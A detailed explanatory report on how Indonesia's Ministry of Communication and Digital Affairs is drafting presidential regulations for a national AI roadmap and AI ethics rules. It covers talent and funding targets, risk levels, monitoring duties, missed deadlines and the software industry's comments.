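# Komdigi's national AI roadmap and the drafting of Indonesia's AI regulation

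## Who is drafting Indonesia's AI rules, and how far have they got?

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) is drafting two presidential regulations on artificial intelligence. One would give legal force to a national AI roadmap for 2026–2029, a plan to train people, build computing capacity and use AI in government and industry. The other would set ethical rules for those who develop or use AI. Komdigi began the work in 2025 and meant to finish it that year. Both drafts need President Prabowo Subianto's signature, and as of early December 2026 there was no report that he had signed either.

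Indonesia has no statute on AI, so general laws on electronic transactions and personal data apply to anyone who builds or uses an AI system there. The government also hopes AI will bring large economic gains. Juwita (2025), in *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move* (The Jakarta Post), links those hopes to Prabowo's goal of 8 percent growth by the end of his term in 2029 and to the older ambition of making Indonesia a high-income country by 2045. Komdigi's officials are therefore both promoting AI and writing the rules for it.

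### From Kominfo to Komdigi

Komdigi took its present name in October 2024, when Prabowo formed his cabinet. It was previously Kominfo, the Ministry of Communication and Informatics. Prabowo made the change through a series of presidential regulations. *Peraturan Presiden Nomor 139 Tahun 2024* (2024) provisionally rearranged tasks so that work could continue while responsibilities moved between ministries. A drafting paper by Komdigi lists Kominfo among the ministries whose tasks shifted significantly. Komdigi identifies Presidential Regulation No. 140 of 2024, on the organisation of the ministries, as its founding instrument. *Peraturan Presiden Nomor 174 Tahun 2024* (2024) deals only with Komdigi and sets out its functions.

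Komdigi is responsible for digital infrastructure, supervision of the digital space, personal data protection, and public communication and the media. Its five-year plan, *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Digital Nomor 16 Tahun 2025* (2025), describes it as the government's "leading sector" for digital transformation. This coordinating role does not give Komdigi authority over how hospitals, banks or schools use AI, which other ministries and regulators still oversee.

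Meutya Hafid, the minister, answers directly to the president. She has argued for regulation largely on grounds of accountability. In June 2026, as Antara News reported in *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026), she recalled that the government had blocked a service called World Apps the year before for collecting biometric data. The number of people who sold scans of their eyes had surprised her ministry. She said that with 230 million people online, Indonesia needed its own AI rules.

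Most of the public statements about the drafting, and most of its deadlines, have come from Nezar Patria. *AI regulations slated for this year amid talent, investment shortage* (Uli, 2025) gives his title as second deputy minister. A deputy minister at Komdigi helps to formulate policy and coordinates it between the ministry's units. Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, the director general of digital ecosystems, ranks below Nezar and announced the roadmap in 2025. Edwin argues for regulation on economic grounds. "This is not about compliance, it is an enabler," he said in *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (Antara News, 2026). He cited a study that found about 80 percent of Indonesians had used AI, while its contribution to productivity had reached only about 13 percent.

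### What the drafters inherited

Indonesia already had a national AI strategy, covering 2020 to 2045. A working group set up by BPPT, the state agency for the assessment and application of technology, produced the text, according to the opening pages of BPPT's *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial 2020-2045* (2020). Later accounts get this wrong. The members came from government, universities, industry and professional communities, and they divided into five groups, on ethics and policy, talent, infrastructure and data, research and industrial innovation, and priorities. The chairs included officials from the research ministry and BPPT, a computer scientist from the University of Indonesia and an executive of the state bank BRI. Staff of technology companies such as Bukalapak, Kata.ai and Nodeflux were also members, and Kominfo had people in the ethics and infrastructure groups.

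Apolitical, an online network for public servants, instead attributes the strategy to a non-government body of scientists and industry leaders. That description fits KORIKA, an AI industry and research body, much better than BPPT. KORIKA's name appears in the strategy, as KORI-KA, but in the captions of diagrams about how government, universities, industry and communities would work together. The list of authors shows that the strategy was a state project with considerable private participation.

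The 2020 strategy also contained a roadmap, with programmes for 2020–2024 and 2025–2045, so Komdigi's is the first national AI roadmap only in the sense that it stands alone. The strategy predates the spread of generative AI from late 2022, and Apolitical judges that it has not kept up well with the technology. Its legal standing was also weak, since BPPT presented it as a policy direction that ministries, local governments and others could refer to.

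Kominfo added a narrower document in December 2023, Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023 on AI ethics. A circular gives guidance on what a ministry expects of the organisations it addresses, but the circular itself sets no penalty for those that ignore it.

A presidential regulation, or Perpres, is stronger. The president issues it without a vote in parliament, and it is binding, though it ranks below a law. It is particularly well suited to directing ministries and agencies, as the regulations that created Komdigi illustrate. Meutya has said that these bodies will have to write their own AI guidelines once the roadmap is out. According to Juwita, the roadmap regulation will contain no penalties because only a law (undang-undang), which parliament passes together with the president, can impose legal sanctions.

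The penalties therefore have to come from two existing laws, the Law on Electronic Information and Transactions (ITE Law) and the Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 (PDP Law). Heru Sutadi, executive director of the Indonesian ICT Institute, told Juwita that penalties for misuse of AI can refer only to existing laws such as these. He also pointed out that in October 2025, three years after the PDP Law was enacted, the government had not finished its implementing regulations or established the supervisory body it requires. If the AI regulations come into force before that work is done, they will depend on an incomplete data protection system.

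### How Komdigi wrote the drafts

Edwin announced the roadmap on 10 April 2025 at an event in Jakarta held by the software company Salesforce. The news site VOI, in *Komdigi Prepares AI Roadmap To Find Special Formula For AI Regulations*, also quotes Nezar, who wanted flexible rules built on incentives, without a heavy compliance burden. Komdigi had already assessed Indonesia's readiness for AI with UNESCO in 2024, and early in 2025 Nezar had signed a digital cooperation agreement with Catherine West, then the British minister for the Indo-Pacific.

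The agreement led to seven policy dialogue sessions with the United Kingdom, with more than 100 participants from the Indonesian AI field. They covered governance, infrastructure, talent and research, and the use of AI in sectors such as banking, health and education. Komdigi launched the resulting country report on 28 July 2025. VOI's *Komdigi Launches AI Policy Dialogue Country Report* (2025) describes it as a foundation for the roadmap, but it came late to influence the drafting. Komdigi's own talks with stakeholders were due to end three days after the launch, and Nezar declared the drafts complete ten days after it. The sessions themselves may well have shaped the drafts.

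A task force of 443 people, working in seven groups, did the main work. According to Apolitical, its members came from government, academia, industry, community groups and the media, and 39 ministries and agencies took part. On 7 August 2025 Nezar said the discussions had taken about 21 meetings over almost six weeks, with 300 to 350 people at a time, according to VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed* (2025). Meetings of that size can collect the views of many ministries quickly but are less suited to settling wording, and the public accounts do not identify who did that.

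Komdigi opened the public consultation the next day, 8 August. It asked for comments by email on the white paper containing the roadmap and on a concept for AI ethics guidelines, according to the OECD's entry *Public Consultation White Paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). Neither text was a draft presidential regulation. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 22 August as the closing date, which allowed two weeks for a white paper of about 179 pages. Komdigi then extended the period to 29 August, according to VOI's *AI Presidential Decree Is Expected To Strengthen Regulations* (2025).

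Apolitical reports that the consultation drew more than 400 formal submissions, but no second source confirms this. The number is suspiciously close to the 443 members of the task force. Apolitical's account also gives 22 August as the end of the consultation without mentioning the extension, and it was written with help from AI, according to a note at the end. The figure may be right, but it is not reliable evidence of how widely the public took part.

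After a consultation, Komdigi sends a draft presidential regulation to the State Secretariat, the office that prepares such drafts for the president. The draft also goes through "harmonisation" at the Ministry of Law, where officials compare it with existing rules to remove overlaps and contradictions. Nezar expected copyright to need particular attention because the government was revising the Copyright Law at the same time.

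### The missed deadlines

When reporters suggested in July 2025 that the roadmap was late, Nezar replied that it was "still on schedule" and that July had only ever been the deadline for discussions with stakeholders, according to VOI's *Komdigi Calls To Conduct Public Test Roadmap AI In August*. Similar adjustments to the timetable followed.

| Date of statement | Official | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
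| By April 2025 | Nezar Patria | Roadmap complete within three months | VOI |
| 21 July 2025 | Nezar Patria | Public test in August, harmonisation until September | VOI |
| 7 August 2025 | Nezar Patria | Roadmap and presidential regulation complete by the end of September | VOI |
| 16 September 2025 | Nezar Patria | Both drafts at the State Secretariat by the end of September, legal process over by the end of the year | Uli |
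| October 2025 | Meutya Hafid | Roadmap regulation issued in early 2026 | Juwita |
| 11 June 2026 | Meutya Hafid | Release during 2026 | Antara News |

The earliest targets were for a finished roadmap document, and that delay was short, because Komdigi had a white paper to show in August 2025. The later targets were for regulations in force, which depend on the State Secretariat, the Ministry of Law and the president as well as on Komdigi. Officials often spoke of "completing" the rules without saying whether they meant finishing the document or bringing the regulations into force. Nezar called the drafts complete on 7 August, yet in mid-September he told The Jakarta Post that the ministry was still drafting both. In October Meutya repeated that the roadmap draft had been completed in August, and said that it had gone to the State Secretariat and was under review at the Ministry of Law.

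The delay has practical effects inside the government. Ministries are supposed to base their own rules on the roadmap, and in October 2025 Meutya told them, "We do not recommend using AI before such regulations are issued." Taken literally, her advice means that the longer the roadmap is delayed, the longer ministries should wait to use AI.

### Where the drafts stand

The two regulations, on ethics and on the roadmap, were not signed in early 2026. On 11 June Meutya said that Komdigi had since consulted several companies in the United States, adjusted the text and submitted an updated draft to the State Secretariat for faster processing. Antara calls the talks "public consultations" but mentions only companies as participants. Later that month, Juwita (2026) confirmed in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* that drafts of both regulations were with the State Secretariat.

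This was at least the second time the roadmap draft had gone to the State Secretariat, about eight months after Meutya first reported a submission. Komdigi has already revised a draft after submitting it, so another submission is weak evidence that a signature is near. In the same month, Meutya also said, "We are not in a position to regulate the entire sector." Komdigi would provide a broad framework, and other ministries would write the detailed rules for their own fields, so more drafting would follow even after a signature.

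Reports from the second half of the year describe the rules as unfinished. In July the government was still preparing both the roadmap and the ethics rules, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026). On 30 October Nezar warned that an error by an AI agent authorised to act for a bank could cause large losses or even wider economic disorder, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026). The same article reports that Indonesia was relying on the ITE Law and the PDP Law while it drafted the roadmap and the ethics guidelines. Nezar explained the pace by saying the government had to "map out these developments comprehensively first", to avoid overburdening those it regulates. He had also spoken of the need for this mapping in April 2025, when he expected the roadmap within three months.

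The agenda has meanwhile grown. On 12 November, CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that Komdigi was preparing regulation against attacks by AI agents and working with BSSN, the national cyber agency, on the threat. Five days later, Putra's *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (2026) reported that the parliamentary commission responsible for communications wanted an AI bill on the 2027 legislative programme.

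## What does the national AI roadmap propose?

The roadmap exists in two versions. The white paper of August 2025 extends to 2045 and is not binding. The draft presidential regulation covers only 2026 to 2029 and would direct ministries and regional governments to act. The white paper contains the well-known targets for training people, while the draft regulation has the more specific projects.

The white paper says Indonesia "right now is in the early stages of AI adoption," according to Reuters' *Indonesia eyes 'sovereign AI fund' to drive development, document shows* (2025). It lists obstacles including a lack of talent, low research funding and uneven connectivity outside the big cities, as well as the risks of misinformation and data leaks. The Chinese company Huawei and GoTo, Indonesia's biggest technology company, contributed to the text.

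### Three plans over twenty years

*Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap*, Azhar's article for the public-sector news site GovInsider, describes three action plans. One is to build an AI "ecosystem" of talent, research, infrastructure and data, another is to develop AI for priority uses, and the third is to finance the work. The roadmap spreads all three over a short term (2025–2027), a medium term (2028–2035) and a long term (2035–2045).

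Other accounts divide the roadmap into seven parts instead of three. *Kajian Strategi Pengembangan Talenta AI di Indonesia* (Pahlevi, Nugroho and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI talent that Komdigi published, lists ethics, policy, infrastructure and data, research and industrial innovation, talent, investment, and use cases. Only the grouping differs, since three of the seven make up the ecosystem plan, and ethics and policy underlie everything else.

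For research, the roadmap proposes strengthening AI programmes in agencies, universities and companies and opening a "sandbox", a shared platform where organisations from different sectors can experiment with AI. For infrastructure, the government wants more high-performance computing, including the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and a national cloud in data centres under Indonesian control. It also wants public-private partnerships to build greener data centres.

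Indonesia wants a national cloud because it depends on foreign companies. It has 176 data centres, most of them on Java, but Pahlevi and colleagues point out that the providers include Alibaba, Amazon and Google. Data can therefore be stored in Indonesia while foreign companies own the computing power and the algorithms. The government's own data is a separate problem that more chips would not solve. Its open-data portal holds more than 250,000 datasets, but agencies keep records in incompatible formats and officials are reluctant to share them.

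The white paper has ten priority fields:

- food security
- health
- education and research
- reform of the bureaucracy
- the economy and finance
- politics, law and security
- energy, resources and the environment
- housing
- transport, logistics and infrastructure
- arts, culture and the creative economy

The 2020 strategy had five priority areas: health, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities. The roadmap's list of ten covers most of what a government does, so it does little to help ministries decide what to do first. The timetable is more useful because it schedules public services for 2025–2027. In health, the plans for those years include early detection of disease, remote monitoring of patients, and better distribution of medicines and vaccines. Schools would get adaptive learning materials and automated assessment. Government offices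 would use chatbots and data analysis, and transport agencies would use AI to manage traffic and logistics.

The OECD's *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), an April entry from Indonesia's contact point at the OECD, gives a later, shorter list of areas meant to deliver visible results: food and agriculture, health, education, economic and financial activities, and public administration. Transport is no longer included. Nearly two of the three years in the first period have passed, and the regulation that would require ministries to carry out these plans is still unsigned.

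### The talent target

The government wants to produce 100,000 "AI talents" a year. According to Azhar, about 30 percent would be developers and 70 percent would be end-users, who are trained to use AI but not to build it. The developers would be 30 percent specialists and 70 percent practitioners.

| Group | Share of the yearly total | People a year |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9% | 9,000 |
| Practitioners | 21% | 21,000 |
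| End-users | 70% | 70,000 |

The roadmap also aims for 20 million AI-literate citizens by 2029. That is about 9 percent of the 230 million Indonesians who Meutya says are online, so whether the goal is ambitious depends on what "literate" means. A 2025 survey by APJII, the association of Indonesian internet providers, suggests that a demanding definition would be hard to meet. Pahlevi and colleagues report that the country's overall AI literacy score in the survey was 49.96, in a category labelled "not good". The lowest of the four component scores was 44.69 for practical use, where people reported little comfort with AI applications.

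The target of 100,000 people a year is small compared with the shortage it is meant to reduce. According to Azhar in *Indonesia aims to build AI sovereignty through the AI Talent Factory*, Komdigi projects that Indonesia will need 12 million digital workers of all kinds by 2030 and expects formal education to supply 9.3 million, which leaves a gap of 2.7 million. Meeting the AI target every year from 2026 to 2030 would add 500,000 people, less than a fifth of that gap.

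The same number looks large compared with what Komdigi can deliver. Said Mirza Pahlevi, who runs the ministry's Digital Talent Development Centre and is the lead author of its talent study, told Azhar that the target was "extremely challenging". His centre has two main programmes for reaching it. In the AI Talent Factory, university students build systems for government problems by adapting open-source models with data they collect and clean themselves. The ministry and the universities supply the computing power. The Learning Journey is an online course open to the public, with basic, intermediate and advanced levels and a target of 30,000 participants for the year.

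The Talent Factory is still very small. Universitas Gadjah Mada's *Indonesia Launches AI Talent Factory Workshop* (2026) reports that 98 students and 28 mentors from three universities attended an event in April. The roadmap requires about 300 times as many new developers every year, though most of them would have to come from ordinary degree courses, which the workshop figures don't reflect. The Learning Journey is closer to the necessary scale. If all 30,000 participants finished and counted as end-users, they would meet 43 percent of that group's yearly target. But 30,000 is a participation target, and many participants will probably drop out of the online course.

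Specialists are likely to be the hardest group to produce. Pahlevi and colleagues compared the AI curricula of nine Indonesian universities and judged that bachelor's degrees generally bring students to beginner level and master's degrees to between beginner and intermediate. Not every university gave its students real industry cases to work on. Training nine thousand specialists a year would therefore require better courses as well as more places. Such courses need research funding, which the roadmap lists among its obstacles. Indonesia spends 0.24 percent of GDP on research and development, compared with an average of about 2 percent that the study cites from UNESCO.

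Poor connectivity also limits online teaching, the cheaper option. Komdigi chose it to reach the whole archipelago and avoid widening the gap in AI skills between regions, but people with the worst connections are the least able to follow a course with interactive videos and live sessions.

In an August 2025 interview with Universitas Gadjah Mada, Iradat Wirid, who studies digital transformation at the university's Center for Digital Society, welcomed the white paper's attention to social and cultural questions. He thought it unrealistic to expect AI to speed up economic growth unless Indonesia first invested in human capital. He cited UNESCO's readiness assessment and the Human Development Index as evidence that the country was not fully prepared, and he criticised the concentration of digital infrastructure on Java, particularly in Jakarta. He added that blocking and moderating content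 would not give the public "natural immunity" to deepfakes like those that circulated in the last election.

There is no report that Komdigi answered Wirid, but Komdigi's talent study from the following year describes the same gaps in skills and infrastructure. The disagreement is therefore about whether a plan with ten priority fields will put enough money and effort into education.

### Who would pay

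The white paper proposes combining money from the state budget, private companies and foreign partners. In the first phase, according to Azhar, the money would go to fundamental research, public-sector pilot projects, and data and computing infrastructure. Companies, universities and Indonesian start-ups would receive funding later. The government hopes that industry and international investors will come to drive the financing over two decades, and it plans to attract them with wider tax and other fiscal incentives.

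The most distinctive proposal is a Sovereign AI Fund, a state-backed fund that would invest in the country's AI projects. Danantara, the new sovereign wealth fund, would set it up and be its main manager. Danantara would also design other financial products and arrange "blended" financing, in which public money covers part of a project's cost or risk to attract private investors.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that the white paper estimated the fund would be set up between 2027 and 2029 but gave no amount. The paper also suggested more incentives for domestic investors, without details. Danantara controls more than $900 billion in assets and could afford a large AI fund, but that total does not show how much it is free to invest or how AI would rank against its other projects. Without an amount, nobody can compare the fund with the cost of the computing centres and training it is supposed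 to support.

Research, pilots and infrastructure are due for funding in 2025–2027, but the fund would start in 2027 at the earliest, so the state has to pay most of the cost until then. This may explain why accounts of the financing differ. Azhar describes a mixture of sources, while Universitas Gadjah Mada reports that the white paper makes the state budget the primary source of funding for national innovation. Both can be right if the state budget funds the early years and the mixture is the long-term aim.

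Relying on the budget would continue an existing pattern, in which the government provides about 80 percent of Indonesia's research spending and industry less than 20 percent, according to Pahlevi and colleagues. Irzan Raditya, chief executive of the conversational AI company Kata.ai, says in The Jakarta Post's *As users surge, Indonesia falls short on AI talent* that Indonesian venture capitalists have less appetite for new technologies such as AI. He puts funding for the country's entire digital sector at $323 million, against $97 billion for AI start-ups alone in the United States. Start-ups also struggle to get chips, cloud computing and relevant data, he says.

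Irzan's figures support the case for a public fund, since private capital is not filling the gap. They also make the public-private model look optimistic, because a blended fund needs private partners, and investors may remain as reluctant as he describes even when the state offers to share the risk.

### What the draft regulation keeps and changes

The draft regulation keeps the Sovereign AI Fund, with Danantara still its main manager, and suggests fiscal incentives for AI researchers, according to Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026). Wahyudi Djafar, a technology analyst who wrote parts of the draft, told Reuters that Meta, IBM and Microsoft had contributed to it.

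The biggest change is the shorter time horizon. Nezar Patria explained in September 2026 that AI develops so quickly that a ten-year policy might prevent the government from changing its rules in time (Antara News, *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change*, 2026). He gave the example of generative AI, whose own developers had not foreseen all its consequences. His argument is good for rules about particular technologies but applies less well to schools, research laboratories and data centres, which take longer than four years to build up and need funding that investors and universities can count on.

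Nezar called the roadmap a five-year plan, although 2026 to 2029 is only four years. The OECD entry gives the period as 2025–2029, so his description probably reflects the original starting date. Even with a signature in December 2026, ministries would have only about three years to carry out the plan, and the Sovereign AI Fund might not be ready until the final year.

Article 9 of the draft creates a National AI Coordination Task Force, separate from the 443-member group that worked on the white paper. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of the law firm Anggraeni and Partners, explain that it would monitor and evaluate the roadmap and keep ministries from issuing overlapping rules. It would also align technical standards so government bodies can exchange data securely. The minister of communication and digital affairs would lead it, with members from other ministries, universities, associations and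 civil society.

Such a body would meet a need. Pahlevi and colleagues criticize the lack of a single institution to coordinate AI policy, with several ministries and agencies each acting separately. But the minister would be in charge of judging a roadmap that her own ministry wrote and leads. Independent members could offset this if they had access to the data and could publish their findings. The OECD entry mentions measurable indicators and periodic reviews, and records that no evaluation has taken place yet.

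The draft would also require investors to include a plan for developing local talent in every strategic investment, establish joint industrial research centres, and test their technology in the shared sandboxes, according to Fitrianggraeni and Putri. The Ministry of Investment would work with Danantara on these requirements. They could bring in some of the training that the state cannot afford, but they also raise the cost of investing in Indonesia, which is competing with Malaysia and Singapore for the same companies. Because the regulation will have no penalties of its own, the government would probably have to enforce the requirements through contracts or by withholding incentives.

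A "fast track" programme contains the projects that should produce results soonest. They include a system for predicting food prices, tuberculosis screening that combines several types of data, and hoax detection. The ministries of health, social affairs and basic education would take part, and Indonesian experts living abroad would act as mentors. The draft also provides for new curricula from primary school to university, with more project-based learning.

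Several uses of AI proposed in the draft would support Prabowo's signature programmes. Reuters reports that in the $15 billion free meals programme, AI would design menus for each region, predict food demand, monitor kitchen hygiene and detect irregularities. It would also use health data to give early warning of emergencies. In the free health screening programme, it would analyse check-up results.

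These plans closely match the meals programme's known failures. Tens of thousands of children suffered food poisoning in 2025, investigators found irregularities in how kitchens were set up, and in June 2026 the head of the programme lost his job and was arrested. AI could help inspectors choose which kitchens to visit. But it would need reliable kitchen records and officials willing to act on warnings, and an organisation with weak oversight may have neither.

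The draft puts the possible gain from AI at 12 percent of GDP, or $366 billion, by 2030. Those figures imply an economy of about $3 trillion, roughly twice Indonesia's GDP in 2024. The Boston Consulting Group's April 2025 estimate, cited by Reuters, was much lower, at 2.3 to 3.1 percent of GDP for Southeast Asian countries by 2027. The estimates are for different years, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the gain would have to grow about fourfold between 2027 and 2030 for both to be right. The 12 percent figure is best read as a hope about what wide adoption of AI might bring, not as an effect of the regulation.

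Derwin Suhartono, a professor of artificial intelligence at Bina Nusantara University in Jakarta, accepts that the government could use AI in its programmes if it had an organised roadmap. But he told Reuters that on execution "it's all rhetoric" so far, and he expects that Indonesia may remain a consumer of foreign products. A model that finds online gambling sites is at least one small exception. Students at Brawijaya University built it in the first round of the AI Talent Factory, and the government adopted it. Pahlevi told Azhar that about 90 percent of the several hundred domains it identified were linked to gambling. By that figure, false alarms were fairly rare, but it doesn't measure how many gambling sites the model missed.

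## What would the draft AI ethics regulation require?

The draft ethics regulation would require companies and public bodies to assess how risky their AI systems are, adopt safeguards and monitor the results. It contains no penalties of its own. The latest version that lawyers have described in detail is dated 27 January 2026. Komdigi has since revised the draft, so the version now at the State Secretariat may differ.

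### From guideline to regulation

The draft regulation began as a concept for ethics guidelines in August 2025. The concept built on the 2023 ethics circular, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia seeks public input on AI roadmap and ethics rules* (2025). Digital Policy Alert notes that it covered AI developers, adopters and users in all sectors. It also listed measures to address risk and included a questionnaire for businesses to assess their own systems.

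Komdigi was already planning stronger rules. VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations* quotes Nezar Patria as promising rules "that can apply in all institutions". According to VOI's *Government Prepares AI Presidential Decree, What Will Be Regulated?*, he said in July 2025 that a main focus would be ethics and restrictions on AI in strategic sectors such as education, health, agriculture and transport. By September, VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* (2025) described the planned regulation as being about "safety and security", though Edwin Hidayat Abdullah spoke of its ethical core values at the event it covered.

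The draft regulation's title now mentions only ethics, but its official purpose still includes safety and security. Ary Fitria Nandini, who drafts legislation in Komdigi's legal bureau, explains in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial* that the regulation is meant to promote ethical and responsible AI through safety and security measures. Nandini wrote it in response to a student's questions about the plans.

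Much of the January draft's structure was already in the guideline concept. When the Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, commented on the concept in August 2025, it discussed a risk-based approach, separate roles for different companies, self-assessment, incident reporting, and exemptions for defence, security and non-commercial use. Fitrianggraeni and Putri summarise a later version, labelled 2025, with three levels of risk and technical measures that include stress testing. The two detailed accounts of the 2026 text, MT Advisory's *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026) and an article on the legal site Mondaq, do not mention stress testing.

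The largest change is from guidance to binding rules. For example, under the guideline concept it was only good practice for AI systems not to make final decisions on their own in matters that significantly affect human rights, life or well-being. Gunadi, Timur and Miyata (2026), in *Indonesia*, a guide by lawyers at the Jakarta firm ABNR, expect such measures to become binding minimum safeguards. The January draft includes "governance and human control" among its minimum safeguards, according to MT Advisory.

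### Three levels of risk

Article 6 divides AI uses into three levels, and Article 7 defines them. The examples come mainly from the draft's appendix.

| Risk level | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Threatens users' safety and human rights | Real-time face recognition in public spaces without a legal basis; public social scoring |
| High | Uses specific personal data, or may significantly affect rights, safety, essential services or other sensitive areas | Support for medical diagnosis; assessment of creditworthiness |
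| Low | Poses little or no threat to human rights or public safety | A chatbot that gives office hours; product recommendations in an online shop |

"Specific personal data" is the PDP Law's category for sensitive information. It includes health, biometric and genetic data, criminal records, children's data and personal financial data. The sensitive areas include employment, education, law enforcement and access to finance.

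These definitions leave some cases open. A system that moderately affects people and uses no sensitive data does not clearly fit the high or the low level. High and unacceptable risk are also hard to separate, because high risk depends on a "significant impact" on rights and unacceptable risk on a threat to them. The examples help, but regulators would have to decide most cases themselves.

Lawyers' accounts differ on whether the draft bans unacceptable uses. MT Advisory says it does. Mondaq's article-by-article summary describes how Article 7 defines the category but mentions no ban. "Unacceptable" naturally implies a ban, but the final text should state it expressly. Even then, a ban on face recognition would be limited, since the appendix covers only surveillance "without a legal basis". An agency that could cite a suitable law might still scan crowds in real time.

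### Monitoring, exemptions and the two-year preparation

Article 9 requires ministries, other public institutions and "sector actors" to monitor and evaluate how they apply AI ethics. Sector actors are the organisations that supply data for AI, develop it, provide it to others or operate it. There are four ways to do the monitoring:

- **Self-assessment.** Organisations examine their own systems for bias, weak accountability, privacy problems and social risks.
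- **Incident reporting.** A ministry or institution receives complaints about alleged ethics violations and can forward them to the organisation responsible.
- **Sectoral reporting.** Ministries and regulators report regularly on AI in their own fields.
- **An integrated monitoring system.** A ministry runs a shared system to support the other three.

According to Mondaq, monitoring is compulsory, but the draft provides only that it "may be conducted" in these ways. Gunadi and colleagues, describing the draft as of mid-2026, write that businesses will have to assess their AI risks periodically and report the results to the authorities. Under the draft's looser wording, a company could argue that some other form of monitoring was enough. The draft also lacks technical details for the shared system, such as what organisations must submit and who may see it.

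Article 10 exempts AI from monitoring and evaluation when it is used for strategic and sensitive matters of national defence and security, or for non-commercial testing, development and research. Both uses must still comply with other laws. The exemption does not cover the ethical principles or the risk levels, so a security agency would still be bound by them. But the regulation would not require anyone to check whether the agency followed them, even though the draft lists surveillance as an example of unacceptable risk.

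Article 11 gives ministries, institutions and sector actors up to two years after the regulation takes effect to prepare for it. Article 13 allows, but does not require, the communications ministry to set up a National AI Ethics Forum to coordinate the work, so the forum is not a dependable check on either companies or the government. Article 12 mentions industry, academics, civil society organisations and the media as possible partners in applying the rules.

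### How the rules would apply to a bank

An AI model that a bank uses to assess loan applications is high risk because it processes personal financial data and affects people's access to finance. Either reason alone is enough.

The bank would first have to identify its role. A credit bureau that supplied repayment records for training is a data provider, and the software company that built the model is its developer. The bank is the operator, but it also becomes a developer if it substantially modifies the model.

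Because the model is high risk, the bank would need a data protection impact assessment under the PDP Law. It would also need safeguards covering at least eight subjects, including fairness, transparency, reliability and human control. For a lender, fairness would probably mean testing whether the model rejects applicants from some groups more often without good reason. Human control would mean giving a loan officer the authority and information to overturn the model's result. If the final regulation keeps the guideline concept's rule on final decisions, the bank probably could not let the model refuse loans on its own.

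The bank would next complete the concept's self-assessment questionnaire. According to ABNR's *Building trust in the algorithm* (2026), it covers how a business detects and reduces bias, whether it offers enough accountability and redress, and whether it can explain the system's decisions to users. The bank would probably send its results to OJK, Indonesia's financial regulator, which would then report on the sector. OJK has had its own guidance on AI in banks since April 2025, which it describes as a minimum benchmark, according to the law firm MoFo. The guidance already includes human oversight, so a bank that follows it would have less to change.

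If an applicant complained of an unfair rejection, the authorities could pass the complaint to the bank. MT Advisory's diagram of the process shows mediation, a correction to the system or to the individual case, and a report to the policymaker. If the bank corrects nothing, the last step is "imposition of sanctions".

But the draft does not say what those sanctions are. MT Advisory points instead to the Copyright Law, the ITE Law and the PDP Law. The PDP Law might apply if the bank had misused the applicant's data. If the bank had used the data lawfully but could not explain a biased result, it might have breached the ethics regulation without facing any clear penalty. The draft also has no full licensing system, so the authorities would have no general AI licence to withdraw. OJK might act under its ordinary powers over banks, but the ethics regulation would not give it a new penalty to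 impose.

An office-hours chatbot would face much lighter requirements because it is low risk. It would still need appropriate safeguards, but its operator would mainly have to make sure that it gives correct information and handles personal data lawfully. If the same agency later used the chatbot to decide who qualified for a benefit, the chatbot would probably become high risk.

At the other extreme, if the draft does ban unacceptable uses, testing and human review would not make a public social scoring system lawful. MT Advisory describes social scoring as evaluating people on "behavioral, digital, or personal data" to determine their access to services. A lender that scores applicants by how they use their phones does something similar. The draft names creditworthiness assessment as high risk, which suggests that ordinary credit scoring is allowed, but it would help lenders to know which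 data they can use without their credit scoring being treated as social scoring.

### What the software industry asked for

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) submitted comments on the white paper and the guideline concept on 22 August 2025. Its members include Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Salesforce. BSA (2025) made six main requests, and the January draft meets only some of them.

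| BSA's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Make the guidelines expressly voluntary | No. The regulation would be binding, though without penalties of its own |
| Use the OECD's definition of AI | Largely met in the guideline concept |
| Separate developers from deployers | Yes, in the definitions |
| Limit duties to high-risk uses | No. Low-risk systems also need safeguards |
| Drop separate incident reporting | No. It remains in Article 9 |
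| Extend the consultation to 19 September | Partly. Komdigi extended it to 29 August |

BSA argued that the guidelines would not need their exemptions for defence or non-commercial use if they were voluntary. It wanted the government either to state that they were voluntary or to say that they were binding and hold several rounds of consultation. The choice of a presidential regulation settles whether the rules will be binding. The further consultation that officials have described was with American companies, whereas BSA had recommended repeated talks with all stakeholders.

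The request about definitions was small. The OECD defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The guideline concept's wording, as reported by Gunadi and colleagues, is similar and includes the same reference to "explicit or implicit" objectives. It refers to processing data rather than inference, so it might cover more conventional software. It is still much closer to the OECD definition than the one in the 2023 circular, which called AI "a form of programming on a computer device".

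The January draft goes further than BSA asked in separating roles. It distinguishes data providers, developers, providers and operators, and it counts anyone who substantially modifies a model as a developer, as BSA had proposed. BSA also wanted different duties for each role. Developers would assess training data and its known limits, while deployers would assess how they use a system and whether human oversight is adequate. In the lawyers' accounts, however, the draft's safeguards apply to sector actors as a group. Without a clearer division of duties, a bank could be responsible for checking training data that only its supplier can see.

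There is a good practical argument for the request to limit duties to high-risk uses. Many systems do harmless work such as sorting files, and assessing them in detail would take time away from assessing more dangerous uses. BSA's list of high-risk decisions includes credit, so the duties would still apply to the bank's model. The draft's lighter treatment of low-risk AI partly addresses this concern, if the authorities keep the paperwork short.

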